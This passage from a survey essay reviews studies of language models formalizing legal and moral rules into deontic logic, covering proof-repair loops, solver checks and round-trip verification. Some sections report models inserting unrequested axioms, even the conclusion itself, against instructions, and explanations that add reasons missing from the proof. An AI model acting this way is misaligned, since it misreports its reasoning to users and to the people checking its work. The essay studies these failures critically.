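Changing the translation to P(Daughter) ∧ P(Doctor) is safer. This sentence, unlike Chisholm's, therefore has a faithful formula in KD, but the translator has to notice that "or" works like "and" here. But if the user had added "I forget which one we agreed on", the weaker P(Daughter) ∨ P(Doctor) would be correct. Neither formula settles whether the assistant may make both calls.

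With "must", the "or" has its usual meaning. "You must call my daughter or my doctor" creates one duty, which either call fulfills. Defeasible deontic logic in the form above can't express this directly, because a conclusion contains only one atom. Splitting the sentence into two rules works for the permission but turns the single duty into two.

### How well language models translate legal rules

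Most of the evidence on translating rules with exceptions comes from law. Horner and colleagues had language models translate part of the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code, which regulates how phone companies handle complaints. DeepSeek-R1 first divided the text into short snippets, splitting lists of more than two items. In a second prompt, they gave a model three worked examples and told it to define the atoms, work out the if-then structure, identify the duties and permissions, and write the rules.

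Reviewers scored each translation on six questions: whether the rules covered the whole snippet, followed the notation, matched the text's meaning, used the right deontic operators, had appropriate conditions, and used clear and consistent atom names. A rule that failed one question automatically failed the later, more detailed ones, and an incomplete translation lost half its score.

The researchers also compared the results on 22 snippets with an expert translation containing 52 rules:

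| Setup | Rules generated | Conclusion matches an expert rule | Conclusion and conditions match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one snippet at a time | 47 | 42 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one snippet at a time | 47 | 42 | 31 |
| o3, one snippet at a time | 57 | 44 | 36 |
| o4-mini, all snippets together | 47 | 41 | 36 |
| GPT-4o after further training on other snippets | 45 | 41 | 36 |

The models usually found what the law required but did worse at identifying when it was required. The best setups fully matched only 36 of the 52 expert rules (69%), but every atom in this comparison had the correct deontic operator. An early prompt had produced a duty to close a complaint where the text only permitted it, but Horner and colleagues saw no such error with later prompts.

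Other mistakes were harder to eliminate. Under the code, a company may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with certain other clauses. One translation listed all these permissions but left out the basic ban on closing complaints. Other translations included irrelevant atoms or joined conditions with "and" where the code had "or".

Models also gave the same fact different names in different snippets, such as resolveIn15Days and resolvedBy15Days. A core treats these as unrelated, so a fact recorded under one name can't trigger a rule that uses the other. When given a list of earlier atoms, the models reused them more often, but also in places where they didn't belong.

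The study didn't test rankings, because the snippets contained few occasions for them. This is a significant gap for moral rules. The ban on closing complaints conflicts with the permission to close them with consent, and if neither outranks the other, the proof procedure above can't establish either one. Koumi and Kakas found that o3-mini translated the relative strength of rules worst.

The expert translation is also an imperfect standard. One clause covers customers who are unhappy with a deadline or want urgent treatment, but the expert rules covered only those unhappy with a deadline. Some models included both groups and lost points for it. Horner and colleagues also cite an experiment in which three experienced coders formalized the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Even after agreeing on a vocabulary, they wrote rules with the same meaning only 26% to 53% of the time. A model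 whose rules differ from one expert's may therefore have made a mistake or chosen another acceptable reading.

#### Disagreements between newer models

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones also differ in how they interpret rules. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, formalize ten provisions of European Union law. A solver then searched for cases where two formalizations of the same provision gave different answers. About half of the 304 pairs with enough shared structure to compare gave different answers in at least one case.

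One disagreement was over software that infers people's race from their faces and is sold to the police. Four models' formalizations of the EU's AI Act banned it and four allowed it. The four that allowed it applied the Act's law enforcement exception to any police use, while the others also required that the police had acquired the data lawfully. Legal commentators disagree about this clause too, so the split reflected an ambiguity in the Act.

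Another disagreement came from a clear error. Under EU consumer law, a contract term may be unfair if the customer had no chance to negotiate it. Kimi K2.5 required both of two conditions for this when either was enough. Comparing the two models revealed that mistake, but it can't reveal a mistake they share. Vernie and Grabmair found a shared error in the same provision.

People can also approve bad translations. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four rules that a model from January 2024 turned into code. Three of the translations were wrong but passed human review, though four examples are too few to establish an error rate. One of the three was supposed to measure the distance between a satellite and the International Space Station, but it ignored altitude and measured along the Earth's surface. The model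 also left out time limits unless someone asked for them.

### Assumptions missing from the source

A model can also add rules of its own. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real non-disclosure agreements. Five models translated a contract clause and a claim about it into first-order logic, and the solver Z3 determined whether the clause entailed the claim, contradicted it or did neither.

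In one example, the clause required each party to return materials on request, and the claim was that a party could keep some confidential information afterwards. The model's translation included axioms that were not in the clause, covering permissions, duties to return materials and obligations that outlast the contract. In other translations, the researchers found invented assumptions about harm.

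Wang and colleagues call these hallucinated axioms but don't report how often they occurred. The prompt contributed to the problem by telling the models to write down assumptions from the contract's context. This instruction was reasonable because many conclusions that a lawyer would accept don't strictly follow from a contract's words. When the researchers relabeled an existing dataset by strict logical standards, 71 claims changed from "entailed" to "neutral". A translator will miss these conclusions if it adds no assumptions, but adding them freely may let it prove things the parties never agreed to.

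The solver's errors indirectly show how the models handled this. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's translations, Z3 wrongly found that the clause entailed the claim in 3.9% of cases, and missed a real entailment in 5.4%. With Qwen2.5-72B's, the figures were 12.6% and 14.9%. Invented axioms could explain some of the false entailments, but so could other mistranslations.

The researchers suggest having the solver look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its answer, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. This would suit moral rules well, because a care home manager may struggle to list every assumption behind "respect residents' privacy" but could easily say whether the rule applies when a resident is unconscious.

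### From statutes to moral principles

Some legal translation tasks have clear answers. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, turned US tax forms into programs and used human-written tax returns to find and repair errors cell by cell. The best language model alone was 66% accurate, while the full system was completely accurate on 51 unseen returns. Moral rules have no comparable set of worked answers to check a translation against. Courts can also settle what a disputed statute means, but no institution has that authority over a moral rule such as "be kind".

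Moral principles are also much shorter than statutes, so they leave more unstated. "Don't lie" includes no definition of lying and no exceptions for jokes, surprise parties or protecting someone from a murderer. A model will probably be more prone to add axioms than it was with contracts, and it will be harder to tell whether an added axiom is an assumption everyone shares or a moral opinion the model has introduced.

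The models' perfect record on deontic operators may not carry over to moral principles either. Statutes mark duties and permissions with words like "must" and "may". A moral principle such as "Good neighbors visit the sick" could express either a duty or praise for people who do more than their duty. KD has no operator for such praiseworthy acts. If a front end translates the principle as O(Visit), the reasoner could treat every neighbor who doesn't visit as violating a duty.

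Brevity helps because ten short principles have few cross-references for a model to lose, and one person can check them all in an afternoon. That person can also test the rules on cases where two translations disagree, as Vernie and Grabmair did. The conditions and rankings deserve the most attention because the models in these studies had more trouble with them than with "must" and "may".

### What a solver can show about a dilemma

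In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, published in October 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind used a solver to check moral dilemmas that a language model had found in four classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote a premise P describing the situation and two duties, D₁ and D₂. Z3 then tested whether:

1. P and D₁ can be true together;
2. P and D₂ can be true together;
3. P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all be true together.

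A dilemma passes if someone could fulfill either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed.

The prompt makes the third test easier to pass because it includes the instruction that the duties "SHOULD be mutually exclusive when possible", along with a suggestion to write one duty as X and the other as ¬X. A pass may therefore show only that the model followed the instruction. The test is still useful because models don't always succeed in making the duties mutually exclusive. In a separate batch of 130 invented dilemmas, 20 had compatible duties and another nine had faulty encodings.

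The prompt's own example is faulty. A man steals bread for a starving child, and the encoding amounts to this:

- Premise: Starving ∧ ¬Means ∧ Stolen
- First duty: Starving → Stolen
- Second duty: ¬Stolen

Means stands for a legal way to get food. The premise correctly includes the man's theft of the bread, but this contradicts the second duty, so the example fails the second test. The contradiction arises because the encoding has no deontic operators. It expresses "he ought not to steal" as "he doesn't steal", so it can't represent a broken duty. KD can, because Stolen and O(¬Stolen) are consistent. But the dilemma itself would be inconsistent in KD, since axiom D rules out O(Stolen) together with O(¬Stolen).

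Removing Stolen from the premise lets the example pass all three tests, but the encoding is still unfaithful to the story because the man's poverty makes no difference to the result. If ¬Means became Means, so that he could buy the bread, the duties would conflict just as before. The model has encoded a duty to steal whenever a child is starving, although the man's actual duty is to feed the child.

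A more faithful version would be:

- Premise: ¬Means, Fed → (Stolen ∨ Bought), Bought → Means
- First duty: Fed
- Second duty: ¬Stolen

Here the conflict comes from the man's circumstances. He can feed the child only by stealing or buying food, and he has no money. If he had money, he could feed the child without stealing, and the solver would correctly find no dilemma. But the solver still works only with the options it is given, stealing and buying. If a neighbor in the novel had offered him food, someone would have to notice that and add it as an option.

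The check also doesn't determine which duty matters more. The researchers acknowledge that Z3 examines the encoding, not the story, and that their encoding can't express that one duty outweighs another. They suggest giving the duties weights, but those weights would also need a source, and novels seldom state them.

Mistakes in these encodings did limited damage because the researchers used the encodings only to select training material. They then trained a small language model on English descriptions of the selected dilemmas, rewarding it for arguments that the model itself judged to be good. After training, reversing the order of the options on ambiguous moral questions changed its answer 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it remained about as likely to side with whoever was telling the story. In a moral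 reasoner, the symbolic core would have only these encodings to describe the case, so it would wrongly conclude that a man who could afford bread still had a duty to steal it.

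## Reasons the language model adds to a proof or an explanation

When an encoding fails a solver's tests, a system can discard it, as the Google DeepMind researchers did with the faulty dilemmas from novels. It can also use a repair loop, in which it reports the failure to the language model and prompts it for whatever is missing. The model then adds reasons to those it translated from the text so that the proof will succeed. It may add more after the proof, when it explains the verdict to the user.

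### Logic-Explainer and the crushed frog

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, built an early repair loop for moral explanations, called Logic-Explainer. It takes a sentence about something wrong, such as "I crushed the frog", and explains which moral norm the act violates. The language model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but later systems use a similar design. The loop works as follows:

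1. The language model writes an explanation consisting of several facts and guesses which norm the act violates.
2. It translates the facts into rules for a solver, which already has rules about what violates each norm.
3. The solver tries to prove a violation.
4. If the solver proves the violation that the model guessed, and every fact appears in the proof, the loop ends.
5. Otherwise, the system keeps only the facts that appeared in the proof, asks the model for missing premises, has it guess the violation again and returns to step 2.

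For the frog, the solver starts with the rule that physical harm to an animal violates the norm of care. The language model adds that a frog is an animal, that crushing is a kind of compression and that compression is a pushing force. None of this connects crushing to harm. The solver makes that connection because it treats two predicates as equivalent if their names have similar word embeddings. "Physical harm" has a similarity of 0.67 to "crush", 0.78 to "compression" and 0.82 to "pushing force", so the proof links crushing to harm through "pushing force".

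The conclusion is right, but the proof explains it poorly. Someone who nudges a frog off a busy road also applies a pushing force to an animal, so the same link could classify a rescue as a violation.

Quan and colleagues tested the system on 166 easier and 145 harder sentences. They compared it with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step without a solver:

| System | Valid, easier cases | F1, easier cases | Valid, harder cases | F1, harder cases |
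|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 22.9% | 54.5 | 10.3% | 54.1 |
| Logic-Explainer before any repair | 40.4% | 52.8 | 31.7% | 58.3 |
| After one repair | 53.6% | 54.4 | 41.4% | 59.1 |
| After two repairs | 62.0% | 57.5 | 51.7% | 59.1 |
| After three repairs | 65.1% | 57.6 | 55.2% | 58.6 |
| People | – | 85.1 | – | 83.4 |

An explanation counts as "valid" here if the solver's conclusion matches the language model's own guess, so both could be wrong in the same way. The loop can also produce a match by changing the guess instead of the premises.

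The F1 columns compare the guesses with human labels, so they better measure whether the system found the right norm. The repairs mostly increased agreement between the model and the solver. On the easier cases, three repairs raised validity by about 25 percentage points and F1 by about 5 points. On the harder cases, validity rose by over 23 percentage points and F1 hardly changed.

At first, 87% of the valid explanations for easier cases contained facts that the proof didn't use, but three repairs reduced this to 5%.

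Another test sentence was "I left from the prison without checking out." The model first explained that a prison is an institution of authority and that checking out keeps people safe. The solver couldn't prove anything from this. When prompted for more, the model added that leaving a prison without permission breaks the rules and is a form of disobedience, and the proof then succeeded. But the sentence doesn't mention permission, and the speaker could have been a visitor who forgot to sign out.

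### Repairs with a stricter prover

Logic-Explainer's successors replaced the similarity scores with a conventional theorem prover, which requires every link to be explicit. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these successors, Faithful-Refiner, which checks whether a premise and an explanation together entail a hypothesis. Its test problems come from everyday and scientific reasoning rather than ethics.

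In one problem, the premise is that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the hypothesis is that there are people outside. The explanation is that a man and a woman are at the park. The prover can't complete this argument because it omits the statements that men and women are people and that someone at a park is outdoors. The system identifies the step that failed and prompts the language model to revise the explanation to address it.

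The system also looks for errors in the formulas before trying a proof. It tries to derive a contradiction from the premises, and it asks the language model whether words like "all" and "some" in the formulas match the facts. This second check should catch a formula meaning that all animals are mammals. But it could also make a translation less faithful by quietly correcting a false generalization that the speaker believes.

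With DeepSeek-V3 and up to ten rounds of repair, the share of explanations that the prover accepted rose from 41% to 95% on the easiest of three sets of 100 problems, from 17% to 90% on the next, and from 7% to 73% on the hardest. An earlier version of the system reached 69%, 38% and 31%.

Quan and colleagues also ran the system without the check on "all" and "some". The final share of accepted explanations changed by at most three percentage points, and rose slightly on two of the three sets. But human reviewers found 6 to 10 percentage points more errors with "all" and "some" in the formulas. The prover couldn't detect these errors, because a false generalization supports a proof just as well as a true one.

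### The confused patient

In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) adapted Faithful-Refiner to moral reasoning and asked whether the choice of logic affects the repairs. They wrote a dataset of 103 cases, BENR (Bioethical Explanations and Normative Reasoning). Bioethics is the subject of 47 cases, which include euthanasia and the allocation of scarce resources. The rest cover common sense, default assumptions and words like "must" and "may". Each case has premises, a hypothesis and an explanation that is supposed to connect them.

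They tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1 in first-order logic, KD, and two logics of conditional obligation, with up to three repairs in each. The two conditional logics were DDLE, which ranks situations from best to worst, and DDL_CJ, which is Carmo and Jones's system. GPT-4o with KD did best, producing an explanation that the prover accepted in 80 of 103 cases (77.67%). KD also needed the fewest repairs. First-order logic led to fewer syntax errors but fewer proofs. It did best on common-sense problems, while the other logics did better on bioethics.

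KD's advantage over first-order logic probably comes from its built-in axiom that obligatory actions are permitted, which someone has to add as a premise in first-order logic. A logic with more moral structure leaves fewer gaps for the language model to fill, though that structure may be wrong, as Chisholm's puzzle shows for KD.

All these percentages measure completed proofs. Farjami and colleagues note that they did not evaluate whether the model's repairs were the ones a person would find most natural.

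In one example, a patient with a high fever is severely confused and refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. The other premises are that you should respect people's autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The hypothesis is that you ought to give the treatment. The explanation is roughly that the refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, but a confused refusal isn't an autonomous decision, so that reason no longer counts and the reason to treat remains.

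This sounds convincing, but it isn't yet a valid argument. Someone can have a reason to bake a cake for a neighbor, and no reason against it, without having a duty to bake one. The prover therefore rejected the explanation, and GPT-4o proposed a different first repair in each logic:

| Logic | Premise that GPT-4o added, in brief | Did the system reach a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | A refusal normally counts against treating, unless the patient lacks mental competence | No |
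| DDLE | A refusal that isn't autonomous is no valid reason against treating | No |
| KD | If saving the patient's life is the main consideration and the refusal no longer counts, you ought to treat | No |
| DDL_CJ | If the refusal isn't autonomous, the duty to give life-saving treatment takes precedence | Yes |

The premises added in first-order logic and DDLE stay close to the original explanation, spelling out why a confused refusal doesn't count, but they didn't lead to a proof. The premise added in DDL_CJ led to a proof. It is formalized as a conditional obligation, O(Treat/¬Autonomous), which means that you ought to treat given that the refusal isn't autonomous.

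That formula and the fact that the refusal wasn't autonomous are enough to derive a duty to treat, so the proof no longer needs the two principles it was supposed to apply, about autonomy and wellbeing. The language model has in effect added its own answer to the moral question as a premise, and the prover has only confirmed that the answer follows from the premises.

The answer is also debatable. If the patient had refused the same treatment in writing a month earlier, while lucid, many doctors would think the refusal matters a great deal, but the added premise makes no exception for it.

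### Can repair make a proof less faithful?

The problem in the confused-patient case is general. Let T stand for the original premises, C for the conclusion and A for the premise that the model adds. In classical logic, if T and A together entail C, then A alone entails T → C. Every successful repair therefore adds something at least as strong as "if the original premises are true, the conclusion is true." This conditional is trivial for the couple in the park, but in moral arguments it is often the claim in dispute.

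A model can always repair a proof by adding a strong enough premise. It can add T → C, C itself, or a contradiction. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) takes the first of these from work in informal logic and uses it to put non-deductive arguments into valid form. A completed proof shows that the model found a strong enough premise, which it could have done for almost any conclusion.

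The solver can't distinguish a good repair from a bad one either. Suppose the home-care front end translates the message about the falls as Request alone, while the language model guesses that the assistant should tell the daughter. The core derives a duty of silence. A loop like Logic-Explainer's would detect the mismatch and prompt the model for a missing premise, and the model would supply SeriousRisk. The repair recovers a fact that the first translation missed. Now suppose the message was about a dropped cup, with the same request and the same guess. The loop could supply the same atom, though it would be false, and the core would receive the same formulas.

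Ryu and colleagues found evidence that repair can make arguments valid but less faithful to the original. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite arguments from debates and newspapers as premises and a conclusion. With a simple prompt, 59% of the versions were valid. With AAR, an earlier repair engine that used the same model, all of them were. A language model compared each version with the output of the researchers' own engine and chose the more faithful one. It chose the simple prompt's version 45% of the time and AAR's only 21%. Its choices agreed with people's in about 90% of a sample. AAR often turned arguments that something was probable into arguments that it was certain.

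The researchers' own engine also made every argument valid, so the loss of fidelity isn't inevitable. It separately checks whether each premise is accurate, whether any essential premise is missing and whether any premise is unnecessary. The accuracy check is meant to catch changes such as "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" becoming "All medicines reduce cold symptoms." The engine is also designed to leave some bad arguments invalid when their logical form is itself the mistake.

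Language models sometimes add premises even when told not to. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 write formulas for a logic problem, then told it to prove the conclusion in a separate step without changing them. It added an axiom anyway in 107 of about 900 runs. Of the 105 additions they analyzed, 59 stated the conclusion itself, 17 were common knowledge, 13 had no basis and 12 created a contradiction. The additions tended to come after failed attempts at a proof. When GPT-5 wrote the formulas and the proof together, the researchers found no systematic pattern of this kind.

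#### In defense of repair

A defender of repair can reply that people have always left out of their explanations whatever they expect the listener to know, whereas a proof must state it. For example, someone who says "I crushed the frog" doesn't add that crushing injures frogs. Quan and colleagues examined a sample of Logic-Explainer's failed explanations and judged that about 82% had a coherent argument and lacked only a plausible premise.

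The defender can even welcome the contested premise about the confused patient, because anyone who concludes that the doctor ought to treat relies on some premise like it. Writing it down lets a critic see the judgment and object to it.

This seems to justify adding premises, but it doesn't justify attributing them to the source. The system mistranslates if it presents an added premise as part of what the patient or doctor said, or as part of the hospital's rules, but not if it marks the premise as the language model's suggestion and asks someone to approve it.

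#### Telling a tacit premise from an invented one

One way to test whether the source already contained an added premise is to show both to competent readers and ask whether they accept the premise. The readers shouldn't see the conclusion, because people may accept a doubtful premise if they like the conclusion it supports. Almost everyone would accept that someone at a park is outside. Readers would probably disagree about whether life-saving treatment takes precedence whenever a refusal isn't autonomous, which suggests that the source didn't already contain that premise.

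Another check is to run the loop toward the opposite conclusion. If the model can also find premises for a duty not to treat the confused patient, the original proof is weak evidence that the text supports treatment. Kim and colleagues tried this on logic problems, asking models to prove each conclusion true and, separately, to prove it false. On one of their two datasets, after they removed faulty problems, no setup produced both proofs for more than four of about 200 problems. Moral arguments could easily produce both more often, since they leave more unstated.

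Logic-Explainer would be a good candidate for this test. When Quan and colleagues gave it the correct violation for each of their 311 sentences, it found an acceptable proof for 247 of them within four rounds. If it did nearly as well when given a wrong violation, its proofs would be weak evidence of which violation was right.

Deleting the original premises is an easier test to run, because a solver can do it alone. If the conclusion still follows from the added premise and the bare facts, the repair has replaced the argument instead of completing it. The repair in DDL_CJ fails this test, because the conclusion still follows when the principles of autonomy and wellbeing are both deleted. *ReviewScore* (2025), a system that reconstructs arguments from peer reviews, uses a narrower version that rejects a proof if its conclusion is one of its premises. This catches the crudest repairs but would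 not catch one that adds T → C.

Finally, a person can test the premise on other cases, such as the patient who refused in writing while lucid. A tacit premise should hold in cases the original speaker would have considered similar. This test takes more effort than the others, but it is the only one that also helps show whether the premise is true.

### From a proof back to words

The language model has another chance to add reasons after the core has reached its verdict. In the home-care case, if the front end correctly produces both Request and SeriousRisk, the duty to tell the daughter (r2) overrides the duty to keep quiet (r1). A faithful explanation might be: "You asked me not to tell your daughter, and that counts against telling her. But you are at serious risk of injury, and that comes first, so I have to tell her." The following explanations are just as fluent but unfaithful:

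| Explanation | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "You are at serious risk of injury, so I have to tell your daughter." | It drops the request, which the proof considers and overrides |
| "You are at serious risk, and your daughter has a right to know, so I have to tell her despite your request." | It adds a right that appears in no rule |
| "Your request matters less than your safety, so you might like me to tell your daughter." | It turns a duty into a suggestion |

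The added right may do the most damage, because it sounds like an improvement. The user might reply that the daughter gave up any such right when she moved abroad and stopped calling. This could be a good objection to the reason the language model made up, but it would not affect the verdict, because the core's reasoning did not involve the daughter's rights.

Changes in strength are easy to miss when the verdict is a permission. Suppose the care service weakens r2 so that a serious risk only makes it permissible to tell the daughter: SeriousRisk ⇒ P(Tell). The core would now derive only that the assistant may tell her, not whether doing so is better than keeping quiet. If the language model explains this as "I recommend telling your daughter", it makes a choice that the care service deliberately left open.

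#### Why a model might embellish

A helpful explanation is hard to write from the proof alone, because the proof contains SeriousRisk but not the two falls, which a user would want to hear about. The language model therefore also needs the original message, but that message includes material the core did not use.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models explain decisions such as the rejection of a loan application. Each model received the applicant's details and the three factors that had most influenced the prediction, with a number for how far each factor had raised or lowered it. These numbers come from a statistical method called SHAP. The explanation can be checked against them, although they are not a proof.

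Particular details in the applicant's profile sometimes led the models to make plausible but false statements. When the profile included attributes such as sex or race, the models also gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively, even though the prompt stated that these attributes played no part in the prediction. Using a more faithful model removed the differences in accuracy between groups, and withholding the attributes removed most of the other differences.

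One could apply the same method to a moral reasoner by changing "my daughter" to "my son" in the message about the falls. The proof would stay the same apart from the name, so one could check whether anything else in the explanation changes.

Language models also tend to give the same kinds of moral reasons regardless of the case. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh et al., 2026) gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a broken promise. Other language models then classified the answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86% of the answers fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults, and the average stage was nearly the same for every dilemma.

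Kasat and colleagues then compared the models' justifications with their choices. Overall the two were fairly closely related, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave a high-stage justification for a choice that fit a lower stage. This mismatch was smallest in large models trained for reasoning, such as DeepSeek R1.

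The result is suggestive, but assigning a stage to a choice is questionable because Kohlberg's stages describe how people reason, and a person at almost any stage could favor either side of a dilemma. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may also have rewarded high-minded vocabulary.

None of the 13 models had a symbolic core. They were justifying their own choices, which is a different task from explaining another program's proof. Still, a model that cites dignity and rights regardless of the dilemma may also cite them when it explains a proof that contains only a request and a risk.

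#### Checking an explanation against the proof

A core makes these errors easier to find. Without one, researchers have to work out which reasons influenced a model's answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) defines the faithfulness of a model's explanation by the difference between the concepts it implies were influential and those that actually were. Estimating which concepts were influential requires editing the question many times and observing how the answers change. With a core, the proof already lists the reasons. If R is the set of reasons in the proof and S is the set in the explanation, the explanation drops the reasons in R but not S and adds those in S but not R.

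The proof is also a better standard here than influence on the verdict. Removing Request from the home-care case leaves the verdict unchanged, so a test based only on influence would allow the explanation to omit it. The proof includes Request as a reason that was considered and overridden.

The verdict is the easiest part to protect. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, write that almost nobody has studied how faithfully language models report a solver's verdict. They asked five fairly small open models to report a verdict on whether a short formula could be true. Under neutral conditions, four models always reported it correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. Their remedy is to have the program print the solver's conclusion directly, whatever the language model writes. A moral reasoner could likewise print "must", "may" or "must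 not" directly from the deontic operator, so the language model could not change "permitted" to "recommended" in the official verdict.

Templates extend this to the reasons. Each rule has a fixed sentence, and the program fills in the details from the proof. *Moxia* (2026) describes such a system for mathematics. The component that writes the explanation contains no language model and receives only the recorded steps of the solution, not the problem itself. It produced explanations for 4,770 of 4,780 correct answers and reported that none was available for the other ten.

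Templates can't add reasons, but they sound stiff, and someone still has to word each rule correctly. LLM-COGNICA has a language model reword its engine's explanations, which makes them easier to read but brings back the risk of added reasons. A system could show both versions, so that a user who doubts the reworded explanation can look at the engine's original.

If a language model writes the explanation, it can label each sentence with the proof step it expresses. A program can then reject any label that isn't in the proof and request a sentence for any step that lacks one. But the program can't check whether a sentence expresses the step it is labeled with. A model could label "your daughter has a right to know" as r2, and the program would accept the label even if r2 doesn't mention that right.

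Catching reasons that the language model added requires reading its explanation. *How good is my story?* (2024) proposes having a second language model extract a list of factors from the explanation, with each factor's importance and whether it raised or lowered the result. A program compares this list with the original numbers. The second model receives all the factors that the predictor could have used, not only those the explanation was supposed to mention, so it can't just repeat the expected answer.

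Comparing the two lists is safer than asking a model whether an explanation is accurate. *Explingo* (2024) reports that with the original prompt, a model grading explanations regularly failed to notice when one left out a factor. Comparing lists makes an omission obvious, provided that the second model doesn't add the missing factor itself.

For the home-care assistant, the second model would receive the whole schema and report which predicates the explanation mentions, which way each one counts and which one prevails. It would also need a category for reasons that match no predicate. Without that category, it could not record the daughter's right to know, and the comparison would show no error.

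## Checking a translation by translating it back

A program can compare an explanation with the core's proof, but it has no correct formula to compare an inward translation with. If that formula already existed, the language model wouldn't need to write it. One alternative is a round trip, which translates the text into logic and back again to check whether the meaning stays the same.

People have long checked machine translations by translating them back, with poor results. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gives the example of "tit for tat", which one program turned into meaningless Portuguese and then back into a perfect "tit for tat". Conversely, an acceptable Italian translation of a sentence about a home page came back as garbled English. Somers also sent four texts through five translation systems and back. On one standard automatic score, forward and round-trip quality had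 almost no correlation (−0.04). On another, the correlation was 0.61, which Somers still thought too weak to be useful. The systems often resorted to word-for-word translation, which is easy to reverse even when it is bad.

It is hard to measure whether two English sentences mean the same thing, but a solver can often determine whether two formulas are equivalent. *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (2024) uses this to test language models. A model translates a formula into English and back into a formula, and a theorem prover compares the two formulas. This measures how well the model translates in general. A care home needs to know whether a particular formula matches a rule that a person wrote, so its check has to start from the text of that rule.

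### Formalize, translate back, formalize again

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, describe a round trip with three translations:

- T₁ turns the original text x into a formula φ.
- T₂ turns φ into a new text x′.
- T₃ turns x′ into a second formula φ′.

A language model makes each translation in a separate call, with no memory of the others. T₃ therefore receives x′ but not x or φ. All three translations use the same schema.

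The solver Z3 then tests whether φ and φ′ are equivalent by checking whether ¬(φ ↔ φ′) can be true. If they are equivalent, the rule passes. Otherwise, Z3 can produce a situation in which one formula is true and the other false.

If the check fails, at least one translation changed the meaning. To find which one, a language model judge compares x with φ, then φ with x′, then x′ with φ′, and stops at the first mismatch. It explains the mismatch by referring only to the two items it just compared. The system passes this explanation to a language model, which repairs the faulty translation.

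The system then reruns the faulty translation and every translation after it. An error in T₁ requires a new φ, x′ and φ′, while an error in T₃ requires only a new φ′. The system then compares the formulas again, making at most three repairs in total.

### The test on Texas law

Amrollahi and colleagues tried this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code. The traffic rules cover topics such as overtaking and signaling, and the wildlife rules cover topics such as hunting licenses and protected species. The researchers drafted a schema for each domain by hand, had a language model extend it, and then edited the result.

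They ran the whole system with Claude Opus 4.6 and again with GPT-5.2, both of which newer models have since replaced. They compared diagnosis-guided repair with three baselines: no repair, repairing a translation chosen at random, and starting the whole round trip again. The table shows the share of rules whose two formulas ended up equivalent:

| Rules | Translating model | No repair | Random repair | Starting again | Guided by the same model's diagnosis | Guided by Claude's diagnosis |
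|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | – |
| Traffic | GPT | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% | – |
| Wildlife | GPT | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

In the first runs with Claude, guided repair did best on both sets of rules. It also took fewer calls to the model, with about 7 per repair on traffic rules compared with about 20 for starting again. When the researchers repeated every run twice, the results were mostly stable, but on wildlife rules Claude's guided repair did no better on average than starting again.

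With GPT, guided repair did worse than starting again because GPT was poor at locating the error. It attributed the error to T₁ in 83% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules, so the system kept redoing all three translations. When Claude did the diagnosis instead and GPT still did all the translating and repairing, guided repair became the best method on both sets.

The diagnosis prompt caused much of GPT's difficulty in locating errors. Amrollahi and colleagues rewrote it so that GPT assessed all three translations together instead of in order. On the same failed traffic rules, the share of diagnoses that attributed the error to T₁ fell from 84% to 9%. GPT's diagnoses evidently depended more on the instructions than on the errors themselves.

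#### What the repairs repaired

Most of Claude's diagnoses did not lead to any change in φ, the formula that a core would use, so the rise from 44.7% to 85.3% does not by itself show a large improvement in the translations. Only a repair of T₁ changes φ, and Claude blamed T₁ in 25% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 32% on wildlife rules. It most often blamed T₃ (55% and 60%), whose output is used only for the comparison.

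If the error really was in T₃, repairing T₃ is right, since a faithful formula should not fail the check because of a later mistake. But repeated repairs also give φ′ several chances to match a φ that might be wrong. The judge has seen both formulas, so its explanation could steer φ′ toward φ without mentioning φ. The pass rate after repair is therefore a poor measure of how many original formulas are faithful.

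### Did the rules that passed keep their meaning?

Amrollahi and colleagues also compared the English texts x and x′. They used BART-large, a small language model trained to judge whether one text entails another, to test entailment in both directions. They counted a pair as drift if the texts were unrelated or contradicted each other. The repair loop never used these scores, so they provide a separate check on its results.

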